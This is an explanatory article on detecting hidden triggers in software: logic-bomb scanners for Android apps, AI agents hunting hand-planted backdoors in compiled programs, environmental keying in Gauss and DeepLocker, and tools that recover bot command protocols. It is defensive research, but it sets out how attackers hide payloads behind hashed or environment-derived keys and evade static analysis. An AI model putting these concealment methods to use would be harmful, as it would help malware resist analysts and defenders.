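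Fratantonio and colleagues inspected all 35 apps by hand. One displayed "Welcome to Yamagata Station!" when the phone was near that station in Japan. Two others were more worrying. MyRemotePhone answered any text message containing "MPS:" and "gps" with the phone's exact location. RemoteLock let owners unlock their phone by texting a keyword they had chosen, but it also accepted a string of more than 50 letters that was the same for every user. They confirmed both behaviours on a real phone but still counted all 35 apps as false alarms, so the false-alarm rate of 0.38% on this set is, if anything, slightly too high.

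TriggerScope also flagged all 14 apps in a set of malware. A contractor had written 11 of them for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to imitate malware made by states. The other three were real malware, including "Holy Colbert", which sent spam to everyone in the phone's address book on 21 May 2011.

This is a small test, and every trigger in it used one of the three inputs that TriggerScope covers. A tool that misses one bomb in five would still catch all 14 about 4% of the time. Fratantonio and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen apps in which the tool had found nothing suspicious, spending about ten minutes on each, and found no missed bombs. But logic bombs are so rare in Google Play that 20 random apps would hardly ever include one.

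An attacker can also evade the tool. It cannot fully analyse code that an app loads while running, or native code, which bypasses the virtual machine. The attacker could also move the date check to a server, so that the app contains only a check for the server's signal.

### A replication with far more false alarms

TriggerScope was never released, so Samhi and Bartel rebuilt it from the published description for *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (2021). They ran their version, TSOpen, on 508,122 apps. It finished analysing 405,810 and flagged 99,651 of them, almost a quarter.

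Samhi and Bartel used VirusTotal to estimate how many of these alarms were false. If one antivirus engine's verdict is enough to count a flagged app as malware, 17.2% of all analysed apps were false alarms. With the strictest threshold, which requires more than 50 engines to agree, the rate is 24.6%. Even the lower figure is about 45 times TriggerScope's, and it may understate TSOpen's false alarms, because the check flagged in a malicious app can be unrelated to the malicious behaviour. Samhi and Bartel found many such cases by hand.

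They also wanted to repeat the original test, but the list of harmless apps had been lost. They assembled 11,338 new apps using the same criteria, and TSOpen finished analysing 7,297 of them. The table compares how many apps remained after each step.

| Apps with at least one… | TriggerScope, about 9,300 apps | TSOpen, 7,297 apps |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious check | 462 (5%) | 4,824 (66%) |
| Suspicious check that controls a sensitive operation | 117 (1.3%) | 3,636 (50%) |
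| Flagged check after the final filters | 35 (0.4%) | 3,099 (42%) |

Samhi and Bartel report the last figure as 27.3% because they divide by all 11,338 apps, including those TSOpen did not finish analysing. Dividing by only the completed apps, as Fratantonio and colleagues did, gives 42%. Ignoring well-known code libraries, which many apps share, lowers it to 23%.

The two tools already differ by a factor of 13 in the first row, before the list of sensitive operations has any effect. Timers are a likely reason. TSOpen flagged card.io, a library for scanning payment cards, because it keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit has passed. TriggerScope's numbered clock readings are meant to exclude checks of this kind. But TriggerScope would probably also miss a payload that waits until 14 days after installation, because that check too compares two moments instead of using a fixed date.

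The results also depend on which operations the tool treats as sensitive. TSOpen's list had 12,755 entries, and the entry that caused the most alarms was the function that displays text on the screen. Samhi and Bartel could match TriggerScope's false-alarm rate by removing the 68 most frequently used entries, or by removing more than 11,500 at random. With the random removals, the share of malicious apps that TSOpen missed rose from 46% to between 70% and 95%. These percentages overstate how many logic bombs TSOpen missed, because Samhi and Bartel counted every unflagged malicious app as a miss, whether or not it contained a logic bomb.

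Neither group made an obvious mistake, and Fratantonio and colleagues raised no major objection after reading the replication. The original tool is unpublished and the original set of apps is lost, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the software and how much from the choice of apps. The 0.38% should therefore be treated as a result for that tool and those apps only.

TSOpen was more useful as a guide for analysts. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, and when an alarm was justified, they used it to find the malicious code in under two minutes on average. They collected 34 malicious apps with logic bombs and 34 harmless ones with similar triggers. One of the harmless apps helps students cheat in exams by turning a friend's text messages into vibrations. It compares each message with the fixed word "zebinjo", just as a bot would compare it with a command, so an analyst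 cannot tell from this check alone whether the app is malicious.

### When is an alarm correct?

Two other tools have a reported precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 98% or more, partly because their evaluations used a broader definition of a correct alarm.

*Dark Hazard* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presented HSOMiner, which examines how a check relates to the code it controls and does not need a list of trigger types. In ordinary code the two tend to be connected. For example, an app checks whether the camera is ready and then takes a picture. A time bomb uses the date to decide when to steal data, but the theft does not involve the date. A trigger's two branches also tend to differ sharply, for example when one sends the user's location to a stranger and the other does nothing. HSOMiner measures seven such features and passes them to a classifier trained on confirmed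 examples.

Pan and colleagues ran it on 338,354 apps and flagged 63,372, or 18.7%. According to Samhi and Bartel, the precision of 98.4% comes from a random sample of 125 flagged apps. But Pan and colleagues were looking for hidden sensitive operations, meaning any sensitive behaviour behind a check on the phone or its user, whether or not it is malicious. For instance, they mention that many legitimate games stop working in an emulator. Nearly a fifth of all apps may well contain such operations, but the operations aren't necessarily logic bombs.

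*Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021) looks only for hidden operations that look suspicious given what the app is for. For example, reading the phone's location is normal for a navigation app but suspicious for a calculator. Difuzer uses taint tracking to find checks that depend on information about the phone or its surroundings. It then compares nine features of each check with those of 10,000 checks from apps that no antivirus engine had flagged, and reports the outliers. It takes about 34 seconds per app, compared with 13 minutes for HSOMiner.

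Samhi and colleagues tested Difuzer on 10,000 malicious apps, and it flagged 259, excluding alarms in shared libraries. They checked 102 of these by hand and considered 101 suspicious, for a reported precision of 99.02%. The exception was an app that only warned its user that it was running in an emulator. Only 30 of the 101 suspicious apps (29.7%) contained logic bombs.

| Tool | Tested on | Apps flagged | Reported result | What counted as correct |
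|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriggerScope | Harmless apps | 0.38% | 0.38% false alarms | Nothing; every alarm counted as false |
| TSOpen | Mixed apps | 24.6% | 17.2% to 24.6% false alarms | The app is malware |
| HSOMiner | Mixed apps | 18.7% | 98.4% precision | A hidden operation, malicious or not |
| Difuzer | Malware only | 2.6% | 99.0% precision | A suspicious hidden operation |

Difuzer's precision for logic bombs is about 30% on a set made up entirely of malware. It would almost certainly be lower in an app store, where most apps are harmless.

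### Rare bombs among a million apps

Suppose that an app store has a million apps, 100 of which contain a logic bomb, and that a tool catches every bomb but also flags 0.4% of the harmless apps. That makes 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000 false alarms. The precision is

100 / (100 + 4,000) ≈ 2.4%,

so about 40 of every 41 alarms are false, although the tool is right about 99.6% of the apps. The next table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates, still assuming that the tool misses nothing.

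| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2% (TSOpen) | 172,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.4% (roughly TriggerScope) | 4,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

In a real app store, TriggerScope would do somewhat better than the second row shows, because many apps use none of the three inputs it covers. Fratantonio and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 0.16% across all the apps they had downloaded, which would mean 1,600 false alarms and a precision of 5.9%.

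The number of bombs is also an assumption, but Samhi and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. The 259 apps they flagged probably included about 76 logic bombs, or 0.76% of the malware they tested. In 2020, about 4.4% of the new apps in the research collection they used were malware by the same standard. Multiplying the two percentages gives around 330 bombs per million apps, not counting those that Difuzer missed. With 330 bombs per million apps and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, precision rises to 7.6%.

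A precision of 2.4% is too low for removing every flagged app automatically, but it would still help a team of analysts, who would have to read 41 apps instead of 10,000 to find one bomb. At two minutes each, 4,100 alarms would take one person about three and a half weeks. This estimate is optimistic, because Samhi and Bartel needed two minutes to locate malicious code, and it may take longer to be sure that there is none. At TSOpen's rate, the same job would take nearly three years.

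### AI agents that read machine code

A language model can consider what a program is supposed to do, which fixed rules about dates and text messages cannot. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., February 2026) tests how well this works. Its benchmark, BinaryAudit, uses four open-source network programs with backdoors added by hand. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run tools over many steps, receives only the compiled program and can use Ghidra, which translates machine code into approximate source code. In most tasks, the agent has to name the exact function that contains the backdoor.

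The backdoors resemble logic bombs triggered by remote command. In one, the web server lighttpd runs any command that arrives in an undocumented header called X-Forwarded-Debug. Claude Opus 4.5 found this backdoor within five minutes. It first searched the program's text for suspicious words, without success. Then it listed the system functions that each component uses, noticed one that runs commands, and read the code that calls it.

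Claude Opus 4.6 scored best in the February test, finding 49% of the backdoors. In the later ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also found 49%, and it raised false alarms on 17% of the clean programs. GPT-5.2-codex found 46% at its "xhigh" setting and raised no false alarms. Without that setting it found only 9%, so a model's level of effort seems to matter a great deal.

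The "xhigh" setting produced no false alarms, but the test is too small to show that its rate is low enough for practical use. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex* lists eight clean test cases for that model, each run about three times. If the "xhigh" setting had the same number of runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12%. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001%, as in the last row of the table above. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 runs on clean programs without a false alarm. Across all the models in the February test, 28% of the runs on clean programs produced a false report.

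Grabowski and colleagues changed dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses to computers, so that it ran any command arriving in a message under option number 224. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and the instruction that runs the command, but dismissed both as a normal feature because dnsmasq does run scripts for legitimate reasons. It never checked where the command came from. Taint tracking traces where data comes from, so an agent with such a tool might have avoided the mistake.

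The best models in the ranking came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better. The best score had risen from 21% to 49% in the year before. Still, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), published in August, reports that agents are good at finding security problems in source code but struggle with compiled programs.

It is also unclear how well agents find time bombs. The task list in Harbor's *binary-audit* includes time bombs planted in Caddy, a web server written in the programming language Go, but Grabowski and colleagues left Go programs out of their scores because the free analysis tools could not handle them. They also did not seriously try to disguise their backdoors, which a skilled analyst could have spotted fairly easily. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench*, updated in August 2026, is closer to real malware in this respect. Agents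 must work out what 19 purpose-built programs do, and the programs are protected with more than ten techniques that make analysis harder.

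## What happens when the trigger is also the decryption key?

Solvers, forced execution and code reading all rely on the program containing a readable copy of the payload, at least after it has unpacked itself. Environmental keying removes that copy by encrypting the payload with a key derived from properties of the intended target, such as the computer's name or installed software, and leaving the key out of the program. The program calculates the key from those properties when it runs, so the payload stays encrypted on computers that don't have them. An attacker can also derive the key from a remote command or a date.

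### Why solvers and forced branches fail

In 2008, Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, in *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation*, described a bot that starts recording keystrokes when it receives the command "startkeylogger". Normally that word is in the program, next to the code it triggers. Sharif and colleagues replaced it with its cryptographic hash. A cryptographic hash function turns any text or number into a number of fixed length, and is quick to calculate but impractical to reverse. If c is the trigger value, the test x = c becomes

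H(x) = h,

where h is the stored hash of c. They also encrypted the payload under a key calculated from c in a different way, so h does not unlock it.

A solver now has to find an x whose hash is h. MineSweeper's solver, STP, accepts every operation that a hash function uses, but it would have to reverse the whole calculation.

A toy cipher shows what happens when an analyst forces the branch instead. Suppose the payload is the word DELETE and the trigger value is 3. The attacker moves each letter three places forward in the alphabet and stores GHOHWH. If the analyst forces the branch while x is 5, the program moves each letter five places back and gets BCJCRC. With real machine code, the wrong key produces meaningless instructions, and the program will usually crash before it does anything informative. X-Force can replace a missing file or repair an invalid pointer, but it cannot supply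 the correct key.

An analyst could break the toy cipher by trying all 25 shifts. A real cipher has far too many keys for this, but the trigger value itself may have few possibilities, and the analyst can check each guess against h. (The signature check in the xz Utils backdoor offers no such opening, because nobody can guess the private key.)

### From clueless agents to Bradley

The idea came from research on mobile agents, programs that travel to other people's computers and run there. In *Environmental Key Generation Towards Clueless Agents*, Riordan and Schneier (1998) proposed ways to build keys from data in an agent's surroundings, so that someone who captured the agent could not learn its exact purpose. According to a history by the security company Quarkslab (2012), the data could be the time, the content of a web page or a share price. Riordan and Schneier also described a virus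 that would activate only at a particular internet address.

Éric Filiol, a French researcher, worked out a complete design in 2005 and called it the Bradley virus. Its first part gathers information about the computer, and the virus erases itself if the information is wrong. Otherwise, it uses the information to derive the key that decrypts a second part, which defends the virus against antivirus software. The second part calculates the key to a third, which handles infection, and the third calculates the key to the payload. Bradley also checks for signs that it is being analyzed.

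Sharif and colleagues thought such designs had not become a practical threat because someone had to build the malware around them by hand. They wrote a tool that converts existing malware automatically, to warn defenders before attackers built a similar tool.

### Which triggers can serve as keys?

Sharif and colleagues tested the tool on seven Linux programs in which they had identified 92 malicious triggers by hand. The tool hid 87 of them, or 95%. This percentage depends heavily on the choice of programs, because 52 of the 87 triggers were text commands in a single bot. The count is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's table lists four triggers for one program but its text mentions two. Using the text's number would make the total 86 of 90.

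The five failures were of three kinds. One trigger tested whether two values differed, so no single value could serve as the key. Two compared program names with a list that the malware read from a file while running, so there was no fixed value to hash. The other two depended on a flag that is either true or false. The tool could convert these, but an analyst would need at most two guesses to find the key.

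The tool cannot convert range checks either, such as Sharif and colleagues' example of an attack that runs from the 11th to the 19th of the month. Hashes do not preserve order, so comparing them does not show whether a day falls within the range, and the nine days would produce nine different keys. This limits the method for time bombs, because many real ones, such as Lloyd's and those in the NuGet packages, can run at any time after a certain date. An attacker could replace a range with a separate test for each day, but days are very easy to guess.

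### What a guess costs

The time needed to try every candidate is

t = N × r / s,

where N is the number of candidates, r the number of hash calculations per guess and s the number of hashes the analyst's equipment can calculate per second. Some programs repeat the hash thousands of times to slow down guessing. The table assumes 100 billion hashes a second.

| Trigger value | Candidates | One hash per guess | 10,000 hashes per guess |
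|---|---|---|---|
| A date within a century | 36,525 | Under a millionth of a second | 0.004 seconds |
| A minute within a century | 52.6 million | 0.0005 seconds | 5 seconds |
| A 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 0.04 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Ten lower-case letters | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 24 minutes | 163 days |
| Ten letters or digits, upper or lower case | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 97 days | 2,700 years |

Encryption therefore does almost nothing to protect a time bomb once an analyst suspects that the trigger is a date. Of the 87 triggers that Sharif and colleagues hid, 28 depended on whole numbers that the Slapper worm received over the network. Their tool used a slower hash function than the table assumes, but even at a hundredth of the table's speed, an analyst could try every 32-bit number for all 28 in about two minutes. Only the other 59 triggers, which depended on text, had much protection.

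Even text is often easier to guess than its length suggests. "startkeylogger" has 14 letters, and trying every combination of 14 lower-case letters would take about 20 years. But it consists of three ordinary words, and a dictionary of 20,000 words gives 8 × 10¹² combinations of three, which take 80 seconds to try.

### Gauss

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, discovered the spy program Gauss in 2012 because it resembled an earlier one called Flame. Kaspersky had recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May of that year, most of them in the Middle East. Analysts could read most of Gauss, but not the payload of a module called Godel.

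Gauss puts this module on USB sticks. When someone plugs an infected stick into a computer, the module collects information about the system and writes it to a file on the stick. It also tries to decrypt three sections of its own code and data. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, published by Kaspersky's researchers, describes how it does this:

1. The module lists the entries in the Path setting, which contains the folders where Windows looks for programs.
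2. It adds the names of folders in Program Files, but only if the first character comes after "z" in the Unicode table of characters. This excludes names that begin with a digit or an ordinary English letter. It leaves names in Arabic or Hebrew, for example, or names that begin with "~".
3. It forms every possible pair from the list, joins the two names and adds a salt, which is a fixed string of 16 bytes.
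4. It calculates the MD5 hash of the result, hashes that hash another 10,000 times, and compares the outcome with a stored value. If no pair matches, the module exits.
5. If a pair matches, the module repeats the calculation with a second salt to get the key to the first section. Small changes to the input give the keys to the other two.
6. It runs the first section, which probably decrypts a larger block of data containing the actual payload.

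The salt prevents analysts from calculating one table of hashes and using it against every copy. Securelist lists four variants, each with its own salts and stored hash. But if all four have the same target, finding the pair for one would unlock the rest.

The calculation is quick on the intended victim's computer because the right names are already there. A list of 40 entries gives 1,600 ordered pairs, which a desktop processor of the time could test in about a tenth of a second. An outsider has to guess which names might be on a computer they have never seen.

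Guessing the encryption key directly is hopeless. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) reports that the key has 128 bits, so trying all the possibilities at 100 billion a second would take about 10²⁰ years. Kaspersky's researchers instead tried millions of combinations of known names, without success. On 14 August 2012 they published the salts, the hashes and the start of each encrypted section, and asked cryptographers for help.

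Pairing 2,000 candidates for the path with 2,000 for the program folder already gives 4 million combinations, so the millions of failed attempts rule out only a small set of names.

In late December 2012, Jens Steube, who wrote the password-recovery program hashcat, released a free tool for guessing the Gauss pair. According to Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012), the tool tested 489,000 candidates a second on one graphics card, more than 30 times as many as on a desktop processor. If each candidate is a pair, the card calculated about 4.9 billion hashes a second, so about 20 cards would reach the 100 billion assumed above.

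Suppose that an analyst has a million candidates for each of the two names. This gives a trillion pairs, and with 10,000 hashes per pair the search takes

10¹² × 10⁴ / 10¹¹ = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. A single card from 2012 would need 24 days. Many companies and even some hobbyists could afford this, so the main obstacle is probably that nobody has a list containing both names.

Such a list is hard to compile. A single organisation may have written the program for itself, in which case its folder name might not appear in any public catalogue. The path may also contain a user's name, as in Securelist's sample path for testing, which includes a folder belonging to "john". The analyst would then have to combine every plausible path with every plausible user name. With a billion candidates on each side instead of a million, the search would take about 3,000 years. The analyst also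 cannot distinguish a guess that is wrong by one letter from one that is completely wrong.

Nobody appears to have published a solution. In *What ever happened with Gauss?*, an April 2020 thread on hashcat's forum, abc882 (2020) asked whether anyone had cracked the payload. The thread shows no reply, but this is weak evidence, especially for the years since. abc882 also wondered whether someone had succeeded and kept quiet, which is possible, since an intelligence service would have little reason to announce it.

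### SUNBURST's hashed names

SUNBURST, a backdoor that attackers hid in the network-management product SolarWinds Orion, also used hashes to conceal the names it was looking for, but analysts recovered them quickly. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) explains that the backdoor hashed the name of every process, service and driver on the computer and compared the results with a stored list. If it found a listed process or driver, it paused and tried again later. It tried to disable any listed services.

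The attackers combined a standard 64-bit hash with a fixed number, so analysts had to write their own tools to guess the names. The security company FireEye disclosed SUNBURST on 13 December 2020. By 24 December, researchers had recovered the names, and FireEye had published them next to their hashes.

The difference was that analysts could list likely candidates for the SUNBURST names. SUNBURST checked for security and analysis software, which security analysts use and in some cases sell, but the Gauss pair may be known only to the attackers and their target.

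SUNBURST's list also could not have served as a key. The backdoor continued when none of the listed processes or drivers was present, and a missing name provides no value from which to derive a key. Eckels and colleagues could therefore read the code behind the checks before anyone had recovered any of the names. The hashes only hid which products the attackers wanted to avoid.

### Keys taken from the infected computer

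MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, has an entry for environmental keying. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails*, last updated in October 2025, lists about ten malicious programs and groups. Several of them use less obscure values than Gauss does:

| Malware | Source of the key, or value checked |
|---|---|
| Ninja | Serial number of the drive |
| PowerPunch | Serial number of the disk volume |
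| PUBLOAD | Volume serial number, computer name, user name and time since start-up |
| TONESHELL | Computer name and other settings |
| ROKRAT | Name of a specific victim's computer |
| InvisiMole | A Windows service that ties encryption to one computer |

These keys probably serve a different purpose from the one in Gauss. InvisiMole, for example, encrypts its components after it reaches the victim's computer. If someone uploads copies of the files to a sandbox, the payload does not decrypt, because the sandbox has a different key. An investigator with the infected computer, or a complete copy of its disk and settings, has a much better chance of decrypting the payload, because the necessary value is stored there. A Windows volume serial number has only 32 bits, so an analyst can try every possibility if it is the only secret.

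The entry also includes malware whose trigger is not a key, such as Pikabot, which stops if the computer's language is Russian, Ukrainian or one of several others. That check is an ordinary branch, which an analyst can force. Because the entry includes such cases, the number of programs it lists is a poor measure of how common encrypted payloads are.

### DeepLocker

Hashing works only if the program reads exactly the same value each time, which rules out photographs and recordings, because two pictures of the same face are never identical. DeepLocker (IBM, 2018) gets around this. IBM's researchers hid the WannaCry ransomware in a video-conferencing application. A neural network in the application examined camera images and produced the decryption key only when it recognised one particular person.

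IBM argues that an analyst with only the network would struggle to learn whether it responds to faces or something else, which face triggers it, and what the payload does. It calls the trigger condition almost impossible to reverse-engineer because nobody can list every possible input. But the network has to produce the same key from many different pictures of the victim, so one ordinary photograph might be enough. An analyst who suspected that the target was a politician or a company director could try pictures of likely people. IBM reports no test in its announcement of how well such guessing works.

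DeepLocker was a demonstration, and IBM had not seen malware of this kind in use by August 2018. It uses a neural network to lock conventional malware. The section "Can a model hide a trigger so well that no search finds it?" covers the separate question of whether a network can conceal harmful behaviour of its own with similar cryptographic strength.

### What analysts can still learn

Even without the key, an analyst can usually see that a program hashes some value, compares the result with a stored number and then decrypts a block of data. Taint tracking can show where the value comes from. If it comes from the clock, the analyst can try every valid date. If it comes from a system function that only reports success or one of a few errors, there may be a handful of candidates. Sharif and colleagues recommend that analysis tools use this knowledge to guess plausible inputs for each source.

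The pattern may also reveal that a program is malicious, since ordinary software rarely decrypts its own code after so many comparisons. But an attacker can hide the pattern by packing the program, and Sharif and colleagues expect that it would then be no easier to detect than other packed malware.

The size of the encrypted data limits what the payload can be. The block in Gauss is large enough to contain an attack on industrial equipment like that of the Stuxnet worm. Stuxnet's payload was not encrypted in this way, and analysts had worked out its intended target two years earlier. Kaspersky's researchers conclude from the precautions in Gauss that its target must be important, but the size of the block shows only that a Stuxnet-like attack would fit.

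The published details also allow an organisation that may be a target to test its own computers, which outsiders cannot do. It could feed the names on each computer into the calculation that Securelist describes, without running any malware. Each computer would take a fraction of a second, and one match would give investigators the key to the payload. The test works only if the program is still installed or someone remembers what its folder was called.

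If the trigger value is a remote command, it has to reach the infected computer before the payload can run. Sharif and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders save a program's network traffic along with the program. If the saved traffic includes the attacker's command, an analyst who can read it has the value needed to decrypt the payload.

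## How can a bot be made to show what its commands do?

A bot often does nothing in a sandbox because its trigger value is an order that has not arrived. The bot contacts its command-and-control (C2) server, which the attacker uses to send orders to infected computers, and waits. The server may be offline, or the attacker may have no work for the bot. If an order arrives, it may be to send spam or attack a website, so the analyst has to decide how much of it to let the bot carry out.

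Analysts have little time to observe a bot's commands before its C2 server stops sending them. In 2011, Neugschwandtner, Milani Comparetti and Platzer re-ran 4,333 samples that had contacted a C2 server in an earlier sandbox run (*Detecting Malware's Failover C&C Strategies with SQUEEZE*). They did this several days after the first run, and only 58% of the samples produced recognisable C2 traffic again. When they later shortened the gap to an average of eleven hours, the share rose to over 90%. Some samples failed because they were downloaders that fetched a different program the second time, not because their servers were dead.

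### Reading the commands from the code

An analyst can do without the server if the bot's code contains its commands. Path exploration can recover the words that a bot like rxBot accepts. Lim and Reps (2010), in *BCE*, also work out which Windows functions each command leads to. One of their examples looks like this in simplified form:

```
words = split(command)
if words[0] == "hello":
    if words[1] == ",":
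        if words[2] == "world":
            run("login.exe")
            open_in_folder(words[3])
```

The tool reports the command's three fixed words, the two functions that run, and the use of the fourth word as a folder name. The analyst can complete the command with a real folder, such as C:\temp. To limit path explosion, the tool prioritizes branches that can lead to a call to a Windows function.

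However, the solver may produce useless arguments. If a command takes an internet address, almost any number satisfies the path constraint, but the one the solver returns probably won't be the address of a server. The analyst then has to supply a sensible address. Lim and Reps tried the tool on four real bots and call the results preliminary.

In *Assisting malware analysis with symbolic execution* (2017), Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues used angr on a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. They derived its list of commands and the sequence of system calls each command makes. Lucca, Crochet and colleagues later applied symbolic execution to samples from other known families of remote access trojans.

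To watch a bot carry out the commands on a list like this, the analyst has to send each one in the format the bot expects, often encrypted and at the right point in a longer exchange.

### From bytes to behaviour in MegaD

The simplest way to supply an order is to record the traffic while the server is running and replay it to the bot later. But a recording contains only the orders that the attacker sent during that time, and replay fails if either side expects a value that changes from one session to the next. Caballero, Poosankam and colleagues (2009), in *Dispatcher*, encountered the second problem with MegaD, a spam botnet. The bots had to return a value that the server chose and could change between sessions, so the researchers could not reuse an old reply.

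To write new messages, an analyst has to know what each byte means. Nobody had published a description of MegaD's messages, and Caballero and colleagues had the bot's program but not the server's. Their tool, Dispatcher, uses taint tracking to follow the bytes the bot receives. For example, when the bot opens a network connection, Dispatcher checks which bytes supplied the address and port.

The message below is made up but follows the format researchers recovered for one type of MegaD order. It names a mail server, mail.test, and port 25, the usual port for email. Everything except the server's name is in hexadecimal, with two characters per byte.

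| Bytes | Content | What the bot does with it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 00 03 | Reads three blocks of 8 bytes | Length |
| 2–3 | 01 00 | Expects a constant | Version |
| 4–5 | 00 21 | Compares it with several constants | Type of message |
| 6–9 | 00 00 00 00 | Checks it, then apparently ignores it | Unknown |
| 10–11 | 00 19 | Connects to this port | Port 25 |
| 12–21 | "mail.test" and a zero byte | Connects to this server | Server name |
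| 22–25 | Any value | Nothing | Padding |

Dispatcher labelled most such fields automatically, but the researchers had to identify the message-type field themselves. They looked for a field that the bot compares with several constants and that changes the format of the rest of the message.

MegaD encrypts all but the first two bytes of each message, so Dispatcher has to find the message in memory after the bot decrypts it. It looks for functions that execute at least 20 instructions, more than 55% of them arithmetic or bitwise, because encryption consists largely of such instructions. In about 3.6 million function calls recorded from several programs, this rule found all the known encryption and compression functions. It also flagged 87 other calls, a false-alarm rate of 0.002%.

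Messages from the bot require a different method, because most of their content does not come from the network. Dispatcher starts with the finished message, just before the bot encrypts it, and traces each byte back to its source. A new field begins wherever two neighbouring bytes have different sources. In the bot's report on the infected computer, the first four bytes before encryption are constants in the program. The next eight come from an earlier server message, and the two after that are the result of an addition, because they hold a length.

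Caballero and colleagues used Dispatcher to recover the formats of 15 messages and wrote them as a grammar, which correctly parsed every message in another recorded session. They also tested Dispatcher on 12 messages from documented protocols, such as those for web pages and file transfer, where the right answers were known. It made 5 errors in identifying the smallest fields, compared with 34 for Wireshark, a popular network analyser with handwritten rules. Dispatcher did worse at grouping fields into larger units, making 8 errors while Wireshark made none.

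They then used the formats to change a live conversation:

1. The C2 server ordered the bot to test whether it could send mail through a given server.
2. The researchers' network blocked outgoing mail, so the bot reported an error. The C2 server sent nothing more about spam.
3. In a new session, the researchers stopped the bot just before it encrypted the error report and replaced the report with one announcing success.
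4. The bot went on to receive a template for the spam and a list of addresses, although it still could not send any mail.

After step 2, an ordinary sandbox run would have recorded a bot that failed to make one connection and then did nothing more. Changing just one message revealed the next stage of the operation.

The orders in this experiment still came from the attacker's servers. To replace them, an analyst also has to encrypt messages in a way the bot accepts. In *Grammar and Model Extraction for Security Applications using Dynamic Program Binary Analysis*, Caballero Bayerri (2010) solved this for MegaD and another botnet, Kraken, by cutting the encryption routines out of the malware and reusing them in a separate program. He didn't have to work out how the encryption worked.

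Dispatcher also describes only messages that appear in a recording. If MegaD had a command to delete files and nobody sent it during the recorded sessions, the grammar would not contain it.

### Learning which message comes when

Many bots accept a command only after a login or some other exchange. An analyst can describe these rules as a state machine, a map of the stages of a conversation and the messages that lead from one stage to the next. *PISE* (Marcovich, Grumberg and Nakibly, 2023) describes an earlier method that learned such a map by sending sequences of messages to a botnet's live servers. That method needed servers that would answer and relied on other tools for the message formats, whereas PISE needs only the bot's program.

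Suppose a bot sends a greeting and waits for a reply. If the first byte of the reply is 1, the bot accepts two commands, 7 to list files and 9 to disconnect. PISE would proceed roughly as follows.

1. It starts with an empty conversation. Symbolic execution shows that the bot can send the greeting.
2. It then looks for messages that can follow the greeting. The solver returns examples such as (1, 40, 12) and (1, 7, 200). Only the first byte is the same in all of them, so PISE records a message type with the rule "first byte = 1".
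3. It runs the bot through the greeting and a reply of this type, and discovers commands 7 and 9.
4. It tries other orders, such as command 7 straight after the greeting, and finds that the bot does not accept them.

If a new message type overlaps with an old one, PISE splits them into types that do not overlap and, if necessary, starts learning again. When the map seems complete, PISE checks it against a set of test conversations. The tests cannot cover every possible conversation, so the map may lack a stage they did not reach.

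The method also assumes that the conversation has a finite number of stages. This would be false if, for example, the server had to confirm every file the bot had announced and the number of files had no upper limit, because the map would need a new stage for every possible number. Marcovich and colleagues tested PISE on several real protocols, including the one used by Gh0st RAT, a remote access trojan.

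*Reconstructing C2 Servers for Remote Access Trojans with Symbolic Execution* (Borzacchiello, Coppa and colleagues, 2019) uses symbolic execution to build a substitute server. When the real server is gone, an analyst can connect the malware to the substitute and watch its commands run. The paper evaluates this on two real samples, which shows that it can work but not how often. Path explosion also affects these tools, and a search can get stuck at decryption, as it did with the bot Dexter.

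### Blocking one server to find the next

Neugschwandtner and colleagues built Squeeze, a tool that blocks the servers a bot contacts so that the bot reveals any backup servers it has. Some bots carry a list of spare addresses, and others use a domain generation algorithm, which calculates many domain names, often from the date. The attacker can calculate the same names in advance and register a few to regain control of the bots.

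Blocking all traffic might keep the bot from ever starting, though it would be simpler. A downloader has to fetch the bot first, and more than 10% of the samples checked their internet connection by contacting a popular site such as Google.

Squeeze treats each connection as a branch with two outcomes, allowed or blocked, and uses snapshots of the whole virtual machine to go back and try the other outcome. To limit path explosion, it uses prior knowledge of command-and-control traffic to choose which connections to block. One strategy blocks servers already known to send commands, then at first also blocks any other connections the bot's processes try. The other allows each connection until its traffic matches one of 192 known patterns, then returns to an earlier snapshot and blocks that connection.

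Squeeze also shortens waits by limiting sleep calls to half a second and moving the clock forward when a program repeatedly checks the time. One sample of the malware family Pakes revealed 20 additional addresses only after Squeeze had skipped more than half an hour.

| | Block known servers | Block after a pattern matches |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 4,013 | 4,333 |
| Contacted a recognisable C2 server again | 54% | 58% |
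| Showed no further network activity after that | 44% | 43% |
| Revealed a new, confirmed C2 server | 9% | 8% |
| New confirmed servers in total | 201 | 185 |
| Increase over the earlier sandbox runs | 12.6% | 19.7% |

The percentages in the middle three rows refer to all samples. Most bots that lost their server therefore had no backup that Squeeze could reveal in its six minutes per sample. Leaked source code for the Zeus family confirmed that a new bot depends on a single server for its configuration.

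Neugschwandtner and colleagues emphasise the 19.7% increase, but the same strategy added only 12% when they used it on more than 32,000 samples over three months. Even this may overstate the effect of blocking, because they compared Squeeze with earlier runs in an ordinary sandbox, which last four minutes by default. Some of the new servers might also have appeared in a second, longer run without blocking. On the other hand, the patterns may have missed some real C2 servers.

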